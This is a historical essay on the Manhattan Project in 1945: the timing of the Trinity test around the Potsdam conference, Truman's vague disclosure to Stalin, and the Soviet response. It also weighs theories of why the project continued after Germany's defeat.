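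The scientists were also divided, which made them easy for officials to dismiss. The panel could truthfully report that opinions differed, and the scientists at Los Alamos, who were building the bombs, sent no protest. A joint appeal from Oppenheimer, Fermi, Lawrence and Compton would have been much harder to ignore than one from Szilard, whom Groves distrusted and Byrnes disliked. It might have won a warning or a delay. But even a request for a warning from Bard, a member of the Interim Committee, changed nothing. Alperovitz cites evidence that Bard took the matter to Truman in person, but Burr notes that Bard later denied it and that the White House appointment logs support his denial.

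The disagreement over priorities probably mattered most. The objectors were asking Truman to risk a longer war for an agreement with Stalin that might never come. Stimson and Marshall had an invasion to plan and soldiers dying on Okinawa, and they regarded the bomb as a weapon they were entitled to use. They could understand the warning about an arms race, and Stimson partly shared it, but they did not think it justified holding the bomb back. They considered the alternative only briefly, and the panel's memorandum gave them little reason to reconsider it.

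## Did the Potsdam conference set the date of the Trinity test?

The conference probably moved the test by only a few days. Los Alamos did not have enough plutonium until the end of June, and it was still short of good explosive castings in the second week of July, so it could hardly have tested the bomb much before the 16th. But because Truman was about to meet Stalin, Groves and Oppenheimer chose the first day everything might be ready, even though the forecast was better for later that week. Truman, in turn, seems to have put off the conference partly so that he would know whether the bomb worked.

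| Date in 1945 | Trinity test | Potsdam conference |
|---|---|---|
| 6–13 May | Planned for 4 July | Churchill asks for a meeting as soon as possible, then for June |
| 14 May | Still 4 July | Truman suggests early July |
| 28 May | Still 4 July | Truman names about 15 July |
| 6 June | Still 4 July | Churchill accepts 15 July |
| 14 June | Oppenheimer moves the test to between 13 and 23 July | Still 15 July |
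| 30 June | Laboratory leaders settle on 16 July | Still 15 July |
| 16 July | The bomb explodes at 5.30 a.m. | Truman and Churchill wait for Stalin |
| 17 July | Harrison cables more details from Washington | The conference opens |

### Why Truman waited until July

Churchill wanted to negotiate with Stalin while large American armies were still in Europe. In *Prime Minister Churchill to President Truman*, a telegram of 13 May, Churchill (1945) asked for a meeting in June. "Time is on his side if he digs in while we melt away," he wrote of Stalin.

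Truman also wanted a meeting, but not so soon. He had already told Churchill on 9 May that he could hardly leave Washington before the fiscal year ended on 30 June (Truman, 1945, *President Truman to Prime Minister Churchill*). *Memorandum by the Acting Secretary of State* (Grew, 1945) records that he gave the British foreign secretary, Anthony Eden, the same reason on 14 May.

The next day Grew and Averell Harriman, the ambassador to Moscow, urged Truman not to wait until July. According to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum by the Acting Secretary of State* (1945), Harriman warned that relations with the Soviets were getting worse and that the talks would go better before most American troops had left Europe. Truman mentioned the budget again, but said he would go very soon if the foreign situation required it and would consider early June if the other two leaders wanted it. He probably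 would not have said this if he had firmly decided to wait for the bomb.

The budget does not explain a date as late as 15 July, though. Messages listed by the State Department show that Stalin could come at any time after 27 June. Churchill suggested 1, 2 or 3 July if mid-June was impossible, and promised that the British election would not interfere. On 5 June Truman replied that 15 July was the earliest practicable date. He was at sea by 7 July and reached Germany on the 15th. If he had sailed as soon as the fiscal year ended, he could have arrived by about the 9th, so the budget and the voyage leave nearly a week unexplained.

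Two people recorded another reason. On 15 May, Stimson wrote in his diary about his "master card". He believed that Truman would meet Stalin on 1 July, and complained that they would probably not know whether the bomb worked until shortly afterwards, which fits a test planned for 4 July. On 6 June he noted that Truman had postponed the meeting until 15 July "on purpose to give us more time".

The other was Joseph Davies, a former ambassador to Moscow whom Truman was about to send to London. In his diary for 21 May, Davies wrote that Truman gave the budget as his reason for waiting until July, then told him in confidence about the coming atomic test. Davies may have revised the entry later, because it puts the test in Nevada, where the Americans did not test a bomb until 1951.

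Stimson's note is the better evidence, because he wrote it straight after the conversation. Stimson had wanted a delay himself, and Truman may have been trying to please him. Still, the bomb was probably one reason Truman chose 15 July over 1 July, even if the budget was his main reason for refusing June.

When Truman named that date, he could expect a test result 11 days before the conference. Stimson warned him on 6 June that the test might be late, and eight days later Oppenheimer moved the test date. In a later note, published by the Truman Library, Truman recalled hearing at the meeting of 18 June, 27 days before the conference, that the test might take place within 30 days.

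### What held up the bomb

The core of the test bomb needed about six kilograms of plutonium. Hanford had begun sending plutonium to Los Alamos in February, but the laboratory did not have enough until about 29 June, according to Atomic Archive's *Los Alamos*. If Oppenheimer had kept to the 4 July test date, his staff would have had five days to make the core, check it and put the bomb together in the desert.

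The explosives were late as well. An implosion bomb uses explosive lenses, blocks shaped to bend the shock waves from many detonations into a single spherical wave that closes in on the core. SAH Archipedia attributes the missed 4 July date to delays in casting the lenses. *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn* (Carr, 2021) adds that scientists had struggled to make a reliable detonator and a circuit that could fire dozens of detonators at once (the finished bomb had 32).

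The laboratory needed two full sets of explosive castings by 12 July, one for Trinity and one for a trial without plutonium, and it did not have enough good ones. Many had air gaps inside, which might have made the implosion uneven. Kistiakowsky, who led the explosives work, spent most of a night drilling into faulty blocks with a dental drill and filling the gaps with molten explosive. He later said that if 50 pounds of explosive had gone off in his lap, he would not have known it. He did the work himself because he did not want to ask anyone else to try it first.

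The plutonium left for the test site on 11 or 12 July, and the explosives followed just after midnight on the 13th. So the supply of plutonium ruled out a test on 4 July, but by the second week of the month the explosive castings were at least as much of a problem.

The trial took place on 14 July, two days before the real test, and the first results suggested that the implosion would be too weak. Bethe rechecked the data over the next few hours and concluded that the bomb would probably work. Kistiakowsky bet Oppenheimer a month's salary against $10 that it would work. If the first results had been right, the scientists would have had no time to fix the fault by the 16th.

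### The choice of 16 July

Sources give two explanations for the final date. According to Atomic Archive, every division leader submitted the earliest date his work could be ready, and a meeting on 30 June set the test for 16 July based on those estimates. History Weblog's *The Atomic Bomb Detonates* (2022) says the date was chosen because of the conference, as Truman needed the result as soon as possible.

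The division leaders' estimates made 16 July the earliest possible date for the test, and the conference gave Groves and Oppenheimer a reason to choose it. Oppenheimer's window had run from 13 to 23 July, and the estimates delayed its start by three days, so the conference did not make them test before they were ready. It mainly kept them from waiting until later in the window.

The planners had a good reason to want a later day, because the weather was likely to be better. Jack Hubbard, the chief meteorologist, had picked 18–21 July as the best period and 12–14 July as the second best. Rain could ruin the electrical circuits and bring down dangerous amounts of radioactive dust over a small area. Central New Mexico Community College's *Testing the Bomb* explains that the planners wanted a wind towards the north-east, which would carry the dust over thinly populated ranch land. Groves knew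 the forecast. In his report of 18 July, in the War Department files, he wrote that good weather had been almost certain from the 17th and about 80 per cent likely on the 16th.

Oppenheimer told his security hearing in 1954 that he and his colleagues had been under "incredible pressure" to finish before the Potsdam meeting. Carr writes that Groves ordered the test for July 16 so that Truman would know the result before he negotiated with Stalin.

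On the night of 15 July there were thunderstorms around the site, and many of the scientists urged Groves to postpone the test. He refused, but he and Oppenheimer delayed it from 4 a.m. to 5.30 a.m. to let the rain pass. Groves's technical reason for refusing, given in his report, was that a longer delay might have had "crippling results" for the complicated equipment. That was a real danger after hours of rain, but the equipment was in a storm because the leaders had chosen a date with a worse forecast.

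The explosion was much bigger than most people expected. On 10 July the laboratory's best guess was still 4,000 tons of TNT. Rabi won the scientists' betting pool with 18,000 tons, which he picked only because others had taken all the low numbers. Carr cites a recent Los Alamos estimate of 24,800 tons, give or take 2,000.

Without the conference, Groves and Oppenheimer would probably have waited until about 18 July. The wait would have made little difference to Truman, because the conference lasted until 2 August. He did not see a full report on the test until 21 July, and he said nothing to Stalin about the bomb until 24 July. It would not have delayed the attack on Hiroshima either, since the gun-type bomb used there did not depend on the test.

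The conference may have done more to hurry the work in June and early July than to fix the final date. But the laboratory was already hurrying because of the war with Japan, so nobody can separate the conference's effect from the war's.

### What Truman heard at Potsdam

Harrison sent Stimson the first news on 16 July in a telegram disguised as a medical report. He wrote that doctors had operated that morning and the results seemed satisfactory and "already exceed expectations". Stimson took it to Truman that evening. According to the National Security Archive, Harrison's second telegram, on the 17th, indicated in code that people could have seen the light from 250 miles away and heard the sound from 50. Stimson took it to Truman the next day.

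Truman knew from the first evening that the bomb worked, but Groves's full report made a much stronger impression on him. It arrived by courier on 21 July, and Stimson took it to Truman that afternoon. Stimson wrote in his diary that the president was "tremendously pepped up" and spoke of an entirely new feeling of confidence.

Truman then went to the day's session with Stalin. The next morning Churchill read the report in full and told Stimson he now understood what had happened to Truman the day before. In Wellerstein's summary of Stimson's diary, Churchill called Truman "a changed man" who had stood up to the Russians "in a most emphatic and decisive manner". Churchill liked a good story and had wanted Truman to be tougher with Stalin, but his description is more believable because he had noticed the change before he finished the report.

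The report excited Churchill too. On 23 July Field Marshal Alan Brooke, the head of the British army, wrote in his diary that Churchill was "completely carried away". Churchill thought the bomb would settle the war with Japan without Soviet help and restore the balance of power with Moscow. Brooke was appalled and thought Churchill was relying too much on one test.

Truman also wanted to know whether he still needed the Soviets against Japan. At his request, Stimson asked Marshall on 23 July. Marshall was not sure, but Stimson believed the bomb would be enough.

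On the morning of the 24th, Stimson showed Truman another telegram, with the dates of the coming attacks. Stimson (1945) wrote in his diary that Truman was delighted and said it gave him his cue for the final warning to Japan. According to the telegram, one bomb "of tested type" would be ready in the Pacific by about 6 August and another by about 24 August, then perhaps three in September and at least seven in December. Wellerstein points out that this schedule left out the gun-type bomb, because nobody had tested it. Truman may therefore not have realised that two bombs would be ready within days of each other.

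Truman (1945) was less jubilant in his diary. On 25 July he called the weapon "the most terrible bomb in the history of the world" and wondered whether it was the fire foretold in the Bible.

The new confidence had some effect on the Americans' actions. On 26 July they issued the warning to Japan without first showing it to the Soviets, which Atomic Archive treats as a sign that they no longer felt they needed Soviet help. But the Soviet Union was not yet at war with Japan, so it had no formal right to be consulted. It is harder to show that the bomb won Truman anything from Stalin. Byrnes thought the bomb gave the Americans an advantage in the talks, but Davies disagreed, according to the National Security Archive, which cites his diary for 29 July.

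### The conversation with Stalin

Truman had to decide how much to tell Stalin. On 6 June he and Stimson agreed that Truman would stall if anyone at Potsdam asked about the bomb. Two weeks later the Interim Committee advised him to mention it to Stalin, and on 18 July he wrote in his diary that he had decided to do so.

Truman told Stalin about the new weapon at about 7.30 p.m. on 24 July, as the day's session was breaking up. Atomic Archive describes him approaching Stalin without an interpreter, but *Truman-Stalin conversation, 7:30 p.m.*, a collection of State Department material, lists Stalin's interpreter, Vladimir Pavlov, as present. Both are partly right, because Truman came without his own interpreter, Charles Bohlen, and relied on Pavlov. Bohlen wrote in his memoirs that Truman had asked him to stay behind so that the conversation would look casual. As a result, no American could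 check what Pavlov said to Stalin in Russian.

Truman wrote in his memoirs that he "casually mentioned" to Stalin a new weapon of unusual destructive force. Stalin showed no special interest and said only that he was glad to hear it and hoped the Americans would make good use of it against the Japanese. Byrnes, who heard about the exchange from Truman on the drive back, remembered a fuller message, in which Truman said that the Americans had developed a bomb far more destructive than any other and planned to use it very soon unless Japan surrendered.

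Churchill watched the exchange from about five yards away. In his memoirs he described Stalin as delighted, and felt sure that Stalin had no idea how important the news was. When he asked Truman how it had gone, Truman replied that Stalin had never asked a question. Bohlen, who was watching Stalin's face from across the room, found his response so offhand that he wondered whether the message had got through.

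These accounts differ on whether Truman said "weapon" or "bomb", whether he said when he would use it, and how pleased Stalin looked. But in all of them, Truman doesn't call the weapon atomic and Stalin doesn't ask about it. Truman later wrote on the back of a photograph, now in the Truman Library (1945), that Stalin "didn't realize what I was talking about!"

Truman probably said so little because he wanted to be able to say he had told his ally, but didn't want to answer questions. Byrnes expected Stalin to ask for a partnership, and Truman and Stimson wanted concessions in return for one. An open discussion at Potsdam would have started that negotiation before the Americans had used the bomb. Truman may also have thought a clearer warning would bring the Soviets into the war with Japan sooner. His one vague sentence could not start the talks on control that Bohr had wanted.

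### What Stalin already knew

Stalin almost certainly understood. In September 1942, the month Groves took charge of the Manhattan Project, the Soviet government had ordered its scientists to restart research on uranium. The order, reproduced in the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *On the Organization of Work on Uranium* (1942), set up a special laboratory and called for a report by April 1943 on whether a uranium bomb was possible.

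Spies helped Soviet work on the bomb a great deal. Carr counts four at Los Alamos alone. The most important was Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist on the British team who worked on implosion. In June 1945 he gave a courier in Santa Fe a description of the plutonium bomb and news that the laboratory was about to test it. By 10 July Soviet intelligence was reporting that the Americans expected to hold the test around then. It is less clear whether Stalin had heard by 24 July that the test had succeeded.

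Compartmentalisation had kept the bomb secret from most of the people building it, and from Truman while he was a senator. But Stalin already knew about it in outline by the time Truman tried to keep it from him at Potsdam.

Soviet memoirs describe a calm reaction. Marshal Georgy Zhukov, who commanded the Soviet forces in Germany, wrote that Stalin told Molotov about the conversation that evening. Molotov thought the Americans were trying to strengthen their bargaining position, and Stalin said that they would have to get Kurchatov to speed things up. Molotov later said that Truman had not used the word "atomic" but that they had guessed at once what he meant.

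General Sergei Shtemenko of the Soviet General Staff remembered it differently. He had heard about the new weapon from his chief, General Aleksei Antonov, and wrote that neither Antonov nor, apparently, Stalin had understood that it was a fundamentally new kind of weapon. The staff received no new instructions. Zhukov and Molotov gave their versions many years later, when national pride gave them a reason to show that the Americans had not surprised Stalin. But what Soviet intelligence knew supports their main point. Shtemenko's account may show only that Stalin did not tell his generals what he knew.

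Stalin could have known about the project and still underestimated the weapon. Gateway to Russia's *How the USSR reacted to the atomic bombings of Japan* argues this about the Soviet leaders and says Hiroshima shocked them. Stalin's daughter, Svetlana Alliluyeva, recalled visiting him at that time and finding everyone so preoccupied with the bomb that he paid her little attention.

### The decree of 20 August

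Hiroshima seems to have changed Stalin's plans for the war with Japan first. According to American Heritage's *His newly discovered diary reveals how the President saw the conference*, Stalin told Truman on 17 July that the Soviet Union would enter the war on 15 August. It declared war on 8 August, two days after the bombing. The magazine suggests that Stalin was afraid the fighting would end before he joined. That is likely, though 8 August was also the deadline he had promised his allies, exactly three months after the German surrender.

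On 20 August Stalin's war cabinet, the State Defence Committee, created a Special Committee to run all work on atomic energy. The Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Soviet State Defense Committee Edict No. GKO-9887ss/op* (1945) lists nine members. Lavrentiy Beria, who oversaw the secret police, chaired it. Only two members, Kurchatov and Pyotr Kapitsa, were physicists, and most of the rest ran Soviet industry or the economy. Besides paying for research, the government was now preparing to build factories, as Roosevelt had done in 1942.

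The Wilson Center says that the committee had practically unlimited authority, and that until then the Soviet Union had put all its resources into defeating Germany and its allies. Peace made it possible to spend far more on a bomb, but it does not fully explain the timing. Germany had surrendered in May, and Stalin did not create the committee until two weeks after Hiroshima. There is also no sign of a comparable order in the 13 days between Truman's remark and the bombing. The attack probably did more than the conversation to make building a bomb urgent.

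Stalin would probably have wanted his own bomb even if Truman had been franker with him at Potsdam. He had been funding research for nearly three years, his spies had brought him much of the American design, and he had little reason to trust an offer that came after the test. But in July 1945 the Soviet Union, the rival American officials expected, had a laboratory and excellent intelligence and few of the plants it needed. By the end of August, the Soviet government had committed to building them.

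Soviet scientists started from American designs. The Wilson Center Digital Archive's *On Development of Soviet Atomic Weapons* (1946) explains that a government resolution of June 1946 called for counterparts of two American bombs, the gun-type bomb dropped on Hiroshima and the plutonium bomb that Groves had hurried to test before Truman met Stalin. The Soviets tested their plutonium bomb first.

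## Why can a race outlast its rival?

A race can outlast its rival when the people running it have another use for what they are building and nobody has the job of asking whether the original reason still holds. Both were true of the Manhattan Project. The president could have stopped it at any time, but no known record shows a senior official suggesting that he should.

### Could anyone have stopped it?

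In one respect, the president could easily have stopped the project. He needed no vote, because Congress did not know what it was paying for, and the strongest objections would have come from a few men who reported to him. On 10 August 1945, Truman took control of any further atomic attacks and his commanders obeyed at once, which showed how fast such an order could work.

Instead of closing everything, he and Roosevelt could also have cancelled the new plants at Oak Ridge, slowed the work, or finished the bomb and kept it in reserve. The table covers the four most obvious moments for a review.

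| Moment | Who could decide | What they knew | Did anyone raise stopping? |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 1944 | Roosevelt, advised by Stimson, Bush and Groves | Bush and Groves knew about the Strasbourg papers; Roosevelt may not have | No. On 30 December Roosevelt approved the start of military planning |
| Roosevelt's death, 12 April 1945 | Truman, whom Stimson and Groves briefed on 25 April | Groves's memorandum ruled out a German bomb in this war and named Japan as the target | No. They talked mainly about the bomb itself and foreign relations |
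| Germany's surrender, 8 May 1945 | Truman, advised by Stimson and the new Interim Committee | Germany was beaten and the first bomb was due in about 12 weeks | No. Groves and Patterson had agreed in March that the work should go on regardless |
| Trinity, 16 July 1945 | Truman, at Potsdam | The bomb worked, and Japan was losing but had not surrendered | No. Szilard's petition asked only for limits on its use, and Truman never saw it |

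Byrnes's proposal of March 1945 came closest to a review, but only of whether the bomb would work.

In December 1942 the project's Military Policy Committee wrote that long delays might make the bomb not worth pursuing for wartime use. This condition for giving up depended on when the bomb would be ready, not on German progress. Two years later, the first bomb was due in August 1945 and the Joint Chiefs did not expect to invade Japan until that autumn, so by the committee's own standard there was no reason to stop.

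Early May 1945 was probably the best time to review whether to continue. In December, a cautious official could still have cited the missing uranium ore and the German attack in Belgium as reasons to keep going. By May the Allies had the ore, the German reactor and most of the physicists, and no bomb had yet been tested. Stimson was also setting up a committee on atomic policy that could finally have discussed the question. After the Trinity test, Truman could decide only whether to use the bomb and whether to make more.

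### Was December 1944 the fork in the road?

Makhijani argued in August 2025 that the government should have stopped the project in December 1944. By then it was clear that Germany had no bomb, and the war was ending. The Americans had also barely begun to make plutonium. The first large reactor at Hanford had started on 26 September, and the chemical plant that extracted the plutonium began work only on 26 December.

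In Makhijani's account, the government instead sped up the project so that it could use the bombs before the war ended, partly as a message to the Soviets. Stalin had only a small bomb programme then and turned it into an all-out effort after Hiroshima. Makhijani thinks a future without nuclear weapons might have been possible if the Americans had stopped. He blames everything that followed on the decision to continue, including an estimated 430,000 extra cancer deaths from atmospheric nuclear tests by the end of this century.

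Makhijani is right that the news from Strasbourg removed the project's best-known justification, but his claim that its leaders chose a new course in December 1944 is much weaker. His own institute's summary of his article refers to "a December 1944 decision", but nobody seems to have made one. On 30 December, Roosevelt approved a report in which Groves took it for granted that the work would continue. Monthly spending was already falling, and the bomb came closer to completion in early 1945 mostly because the plants had begun to deliver fissile material.

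Makhijani also writes that a vision of controlling the world with nuclear weapons won out that December. His evidence includes Bush's remark, made around the time of Einstein's letter, that the world would probably be ruled by those who knew how to apply science. But Bush was talking about science in general. In September 1944 he warned Stimson against exactly this use of the bomb, because he feared that a secret Anglo-American monopoly would drive the Soviets into a race.

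The most obvious reply to Makhijani is that the war with Japan was not ending. In December 1944 American troops were fighting in the Philippines, and the battles for Iwo Jima and Okinawa had not begun. A government at war would need a strong reason to give up a powerful new weapon that was eight months away. This explains why the leaders continued the project, but it doesn't prove they were right to. The military was planning to defeat Japan without the bomb, so a review could have considered whether the bomb was necessary.

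Another reply is that the Soviet programme already existed. Stalin had ordered uranium research to restart in 1942, and he had spies at Los Alamos. If the Americans had stopped, Soviet scientists would have had a good part of the research and no competitor. But Stalin did not commit to building the factories needed for a bomb until two weeks after Hiroshima, and with his country in ruins he might have put off the expense if nobody had shown that a bomb worked. His spies could even have helped by confirming that the Americans had stopped. We cannot know whether he would have stopped too.

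No one could withdraw the knowledge either. Physicists had known about fission since 1939, Fermi's reactor had worked for two years, and the British scientists would have taken home what they had learned. Bush and Conant thought that any country with good scientists and industry could catch up in three or four years. But this objection is stronger for the period after July 1945 than for December 1944. Until Trinity, nobody knew that implosion would work, and until Hiroshima, most governments did not know that anyone could build an atomic bomb.

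All three replies suggest that a halt would have had to come with an agreement like the one Bohr had proposed and Roosevelt had turned down that September. A halt without one might have delayed the first Soviet bomb, but it probably could not have ruled one out. Makhijani himself accepts that "we will never know".

### Escalation of commitment

Social scientists and historians have offered several explanations for why people continue a project after the original reason for it has gone. One is that people want to prove they were right to start it.

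In *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, Staw (1976) tested this on 240 business students. Each played a company's financial officer. Half chose which of two divisions should get $10 million for research, and the others were told that someone else had chosen. They all then learned how the chosen division had done and decided how much of another $20 million to give it. Students who had picked a division that did badly gave it about $13 million on average. Those who had picked a division that did well, and those who had not made the first choice, gave roughly $8 million to $9 million.

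Staw explained this as self-justification. A person responsible for a failure hopes that more money will turn it into a success and show that the first decision was sound. This motive is weaker in someone who inherits the failure.

If this drove the Manhattan Project, the men who had approved the factories should have defended it hardest when it was going badly, and newcomers should have been readier to stop. One episode fits this prediction quite well. Byrnes, who had not been responsible for starting the project, wanted it reviewed, and Stimson, who had been in charge of it for almost two years, dismissed the idea.

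The rest of the history fits Staw's explanation badly. Truman had no past decision to justify, and he carried on without hesitation. The worst technical news came in the summer of 1944, when the scientists found that plutonium would not work in a gun-type bomb, and Oppenheimer dropped that design. The news from Strasbourg was also different from what Staw studied, because Groves and Bush learned that their rival had failed, while Staw's students learned that their own choice had failed.

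The effect is also less certain than it once looked. In 2021 Białek and colleagues repeated the experiment with 365 people and found no escalation, because people put more money into whatever looked more promising. Schultze and Schulz-Hardt got mixed results in 2022, and *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) reported partial support for Staw's findings. The behavior Białek's group saw is close to what happened in the winter of 1944–45. The plants were improving every month, which was reason enough to keep funding them if the goal was a bomb.

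### When an organisation has met its goal

The sociologist David Sills looked at a different problem, that of an organisation that has done its job. In *The Volunteers* (1957) he studied the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis, a charity that Roosevelt had founded in 1938 to fight polio. A vaccine had since proved effective. e-Volunteerism's *Volunteers, the March of Dimes, and the Fight Against Polio* describes the problem as what happens to volunteers' energy and devotion after such a success.

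Sills argued that such an organisation need not close. Its members have learned to work together, and they value belonging to it. Its leaders can look for another goal that suits its strengths, which Sills called a succession of goals.

*Marching to a Different Mission* (Baghdady and Maddock, 2008) describes how the charity's leaders did just that. In 1951, four years before the vaccine was declared effective, the charity's president, Basil O'Connor, compared himself to the head of General Motors learning that his car was about to become obsolete. He asked a colleague, Melvin Glasser, to be "in charge of worrying" about the future. Glasser commissioned opinion polls, drew up 28 criteria for a new cause and considered old age, mental illness, arthritis and birth defects. In July 1958 O'Connor announced that the charity would take on arthritis and birth defects, among other things.

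Many supporters did not follow him. Donations fell for ten years, and an unexpected number of volunteers left. Donations began to rise again only in 1965, when the charity concentrated on birth defects.

The Manhattan Project's leaders, by contrast, already had a second goal before the first one disappeared. They had been planning a weapon to end the war since 1942 and had turned to Japan during 1944. They also had far fewer people to persuade. O'Connor had to hold a press conference and win over millions of donors, while Groves did not even have to tell his scientists that the German threat had gone.

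Sills's idea works better for smaller groups within the project. For example, the Alsos mission had answered its question about Germany by December 1944, but it stayed on to keep German uranium and physicists away from the Soviets. It already had the people, equipment and local knowledge for this, which is what Sills would look for.

Something similar happened at Wilson's meeting in early 1945, where the scientists replaced the goal of beating Germany to the bomb with the goal of showing the bomb to the world. The new goal required the same work they were already doing, which is a reason to be a little suspicious of it.

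### Technological momentum

The historian Thomas Hughes introduced the idea of technological momentum in a 1969 article on the German chemical industry. He developed it in *Networks of Power* (1983), his study of how electricity spread in America, Britain and Germany. Understanding Society's *Thomas Hughes on electric power as a sociotechnical system* (2020) explains that he studied a large technology as a whole system, shaped by social pressures as well as by what was technically possible. As such a system grows, investors put money into it, companies depend on it and engineers build careers on skills that are of little use elsewhere. They all have an interest in keeping it going in the same direction, so it becomes harder to change as it ages.

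Hughes did not think this made technology unstoppable. The introduction to *We Get the Technology We Deserve*, his interview in American Heritage, describes him shaking his head at the idea of a juggernaut that drags society behind it. In *From Deterministic Dynamos to Seamless-Web Systems*, Hughes (1991) gave London as an example. Early in the twentieth century it had 65 electricity companies and 70 generating stations, while Chicago had one efficient system. British engineers knew how to build larger systems, but since 1882 Parliament had passed laws that protected the boundaries of local governments, which did not want to lose control of their electricity supply.

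On Hughes's theory, the Manhattan Project should still have been quite easy to redirect in December 1944. Its factories were less than two years old, and the largest was not yet working. DuPont, which had agreed to build and run Hanford for a fee of one dollar, wanted to leave the business after the war. Most of the workers did not know what they were making, so they could hardly have campaigned to keep making it.

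London's example points to a better explanation of why nobody redirected the Manhattan Project. Local governments there could hold back the electricity companies because they knew what the companies wanted to build and the law supported them. Congress had legal power over the Manhattan Project's money but did not know about the bomb. The scientists who did know had no power over policy. Almost everyone with both knowledge and power was already committed to the project, so it did not need much momentum to keep going.

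Writers on the bomb often use "momentum" more loosely than Hughes did, to include officials' fear for their reputations. That fear was real, but it is closer to what Staw called self-justification.

### An assumption that nobody examined

Bernstein and Sherwin both published accounts in 1975 that started from the wartime papers rather than a general theory. They argue that the project continued because Truman inherited, along with Roosevelt's advisers, the assumption that the bomb was a weapon to be used.

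An assumption like this keeps a project going by limiting the questions people ask. Groves's staff asked when the bomb would be ready. The Target Committee asked which city would best show its power, and the Interim Committee asked whether to give a warning. Each group could do its job well without asking whether to use the bomb, and could suppose that someone more senior had settled that. When Truman became president, the only people who could explain the weapon to him were those who had planned to use it.

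If Bernstein and Sherwin are right, we would expect the news about Germany to have made little difference, because the assumption was about winning the war and did not depend on a German bomb. We would also expect that a new president did not prompt a fresh review, and that any arguments were about how to use the bomb. All three expectations match what happened, which makes theirs the best account of the period from December 1944 to August 1945.

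This argument risks being circular, because the assumption is supposed to explain the silence in the records, and that silence is a large part of the evidence for the assumption. But some of the evidence is independent, such as Stimson's orders to Groves and the Military Policy Committee's plans for follow-up bombs, both from 1942.

The assumption was not absolute, either. Roosevelt and Bush had considered only threatening Japan with the bomb, but they put off the question. Roosevelt had the most power to act on the idea, but nobody had the task of bringing it up again, and there is no sign that the two men returned to it before he died.

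If Truman had properly reviewed the assumption that the bomb would be used, he might well have decided in May 1945 to use it anyway, since the invasion was being planned and his advisers did not expect Japan to surrender soon. Bernstein and Sherwin explain why he never had to make the case for using it.

### After Japan surrendered

Japan's surrender in August 1945 left no wartime enemy to use the bomb against. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Atomic Energy Commission* (2016), many officials thought the hastily built plants had done their job and would shut down. Some parts did, but the most productive plants were still running when a new civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, took over on 1 January 1947.

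| Site | What Groves cut or lost | What continued |
|---|---|---|
| S-50, Oak Ridge | The whole plant, on 9 September 1945 | Nothing |
| Y-12, Oak Ridge | The Alpha tracks, put on standby in September 1945 | The Beta tracks, with a new Beta building completed on 30 November |
| K-25 and K-27, Oak Ridge | No major cuts | K-25 kept running, and K-27 started up in January 1946 |
| Hanford | One of two chemical separation areas | All three reactors, which General Electric took over in September 1946 |
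| Los Alamos | Much of its staff, who went back to universities and industry | Work on more bombs |

Stimson and Marshall approved the plan for the cuts in late August, according to Atomic Archive. Groves closed S-50 and the Alpha tracks because K-25 could now feed the Beta tracks directly, and more cheaply. He was willing to cut back Y-12 even though it had cost nearly half a billion dollars. This is only slight evidence against the idea that he was trying to justify past spending, because the bomb had already worked and the spending no longer needed justifying.

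At first Groves expected to hand everything over fairly soon. His policy, which OSTI describes as "hold the line", was to keep the plants and their staff in good order, complete the construction already under way and save money where he could. By early 1946 he realised the army might be in charge for much longer and dropped the policy. That January he also made decisions about the permanent future of Los Alamos, according to a history from Y-12.

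Momentum, in Hughes's sense, explains more here than it does for the war years. Workers finished the new Beta building more than three months after the fighting stopped. By February 1946, K-25 and K-27 were fully running, and it was becoming clear that together they might enrich uranium as much as the Beta tracks could. The new building was therefore nearly unnecessary ten weeks after its completion. Cancelling it in August might not have saved much, but nobody building only for the war with Japan would have finished it.

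Scientists and technicians were much less attached to the system than Hughes's theory would suggest. The skills they had learned during the war were valuable elsewhere, and universities were offering large salaries. So many left Los Alamos that the laboratory "very nearly perished", according to the history that Atomic Archive reproduces. That history gives much of the credit for saving the laboratory to Norris Bradbury, who replaced Oppenheimer as director, and a handful of others who believed it had a future.

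Sills's theory fits what happened later at Y-12. By the time the Atomic Energy Commission was reorganising the work, the separation machines in eight of the plant's nine main buildings stood idle. Los Alamos wanted to remain a laboratory rather than become a factory for bomb parts. A commission official thought the empty buildings could be used to machine uranium, and asked Y-12 to send a team to learn how to make more bombs of the two wartime designs. Y-12's own history describes this as the opportunity that let the plant survive. Like the polio charity, Y-12 had finished its first job and taken on another that suited its buildings and staff.

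None of this explains why the government wanted more bombs. The best explanation is the rivalry with the Soviet Union. Groves and Byrnes had both treated that rivalry as a reason to push ahead in the spring of 1945, while the war with Japan was still going on, and Atomic Archive describes Groves after the war as intent on protecting America's lead in nuclear weapons. The assumption that Truman inherited can't explain the demand for more bombs, because it was about using the bomb in a war that had ended.

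The air force soon took the same view. On 15 September 1945, less than two weeks after the formal surrender, Norstad sent Groves an estimate that the country needed at least 123 atomic bombs. He based it on the cities of the Soviet Union, which was still officially an ally. Groves thought the figure was too high, but he did not object to treating the Soviet Union as the enemy.

The government still sought an agreement, and in November the United States, Britain and Canada decided to approach the Soviet Union about negotiating international control through the United Nations. Meanwhile, according to OSTI, the project slowed from its wartime pace but "quietly" went on assembling weapons. Y-12's *Nuclear testing continues* describes continuing demand for more weapons throughout 1946. That July, the Americans exploded two at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific to test their effects on ships.

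When the civilian commission took over in January 1947, the United States was still the only country with atomic bombs, and the first Soviet test was more than two and a half years away.
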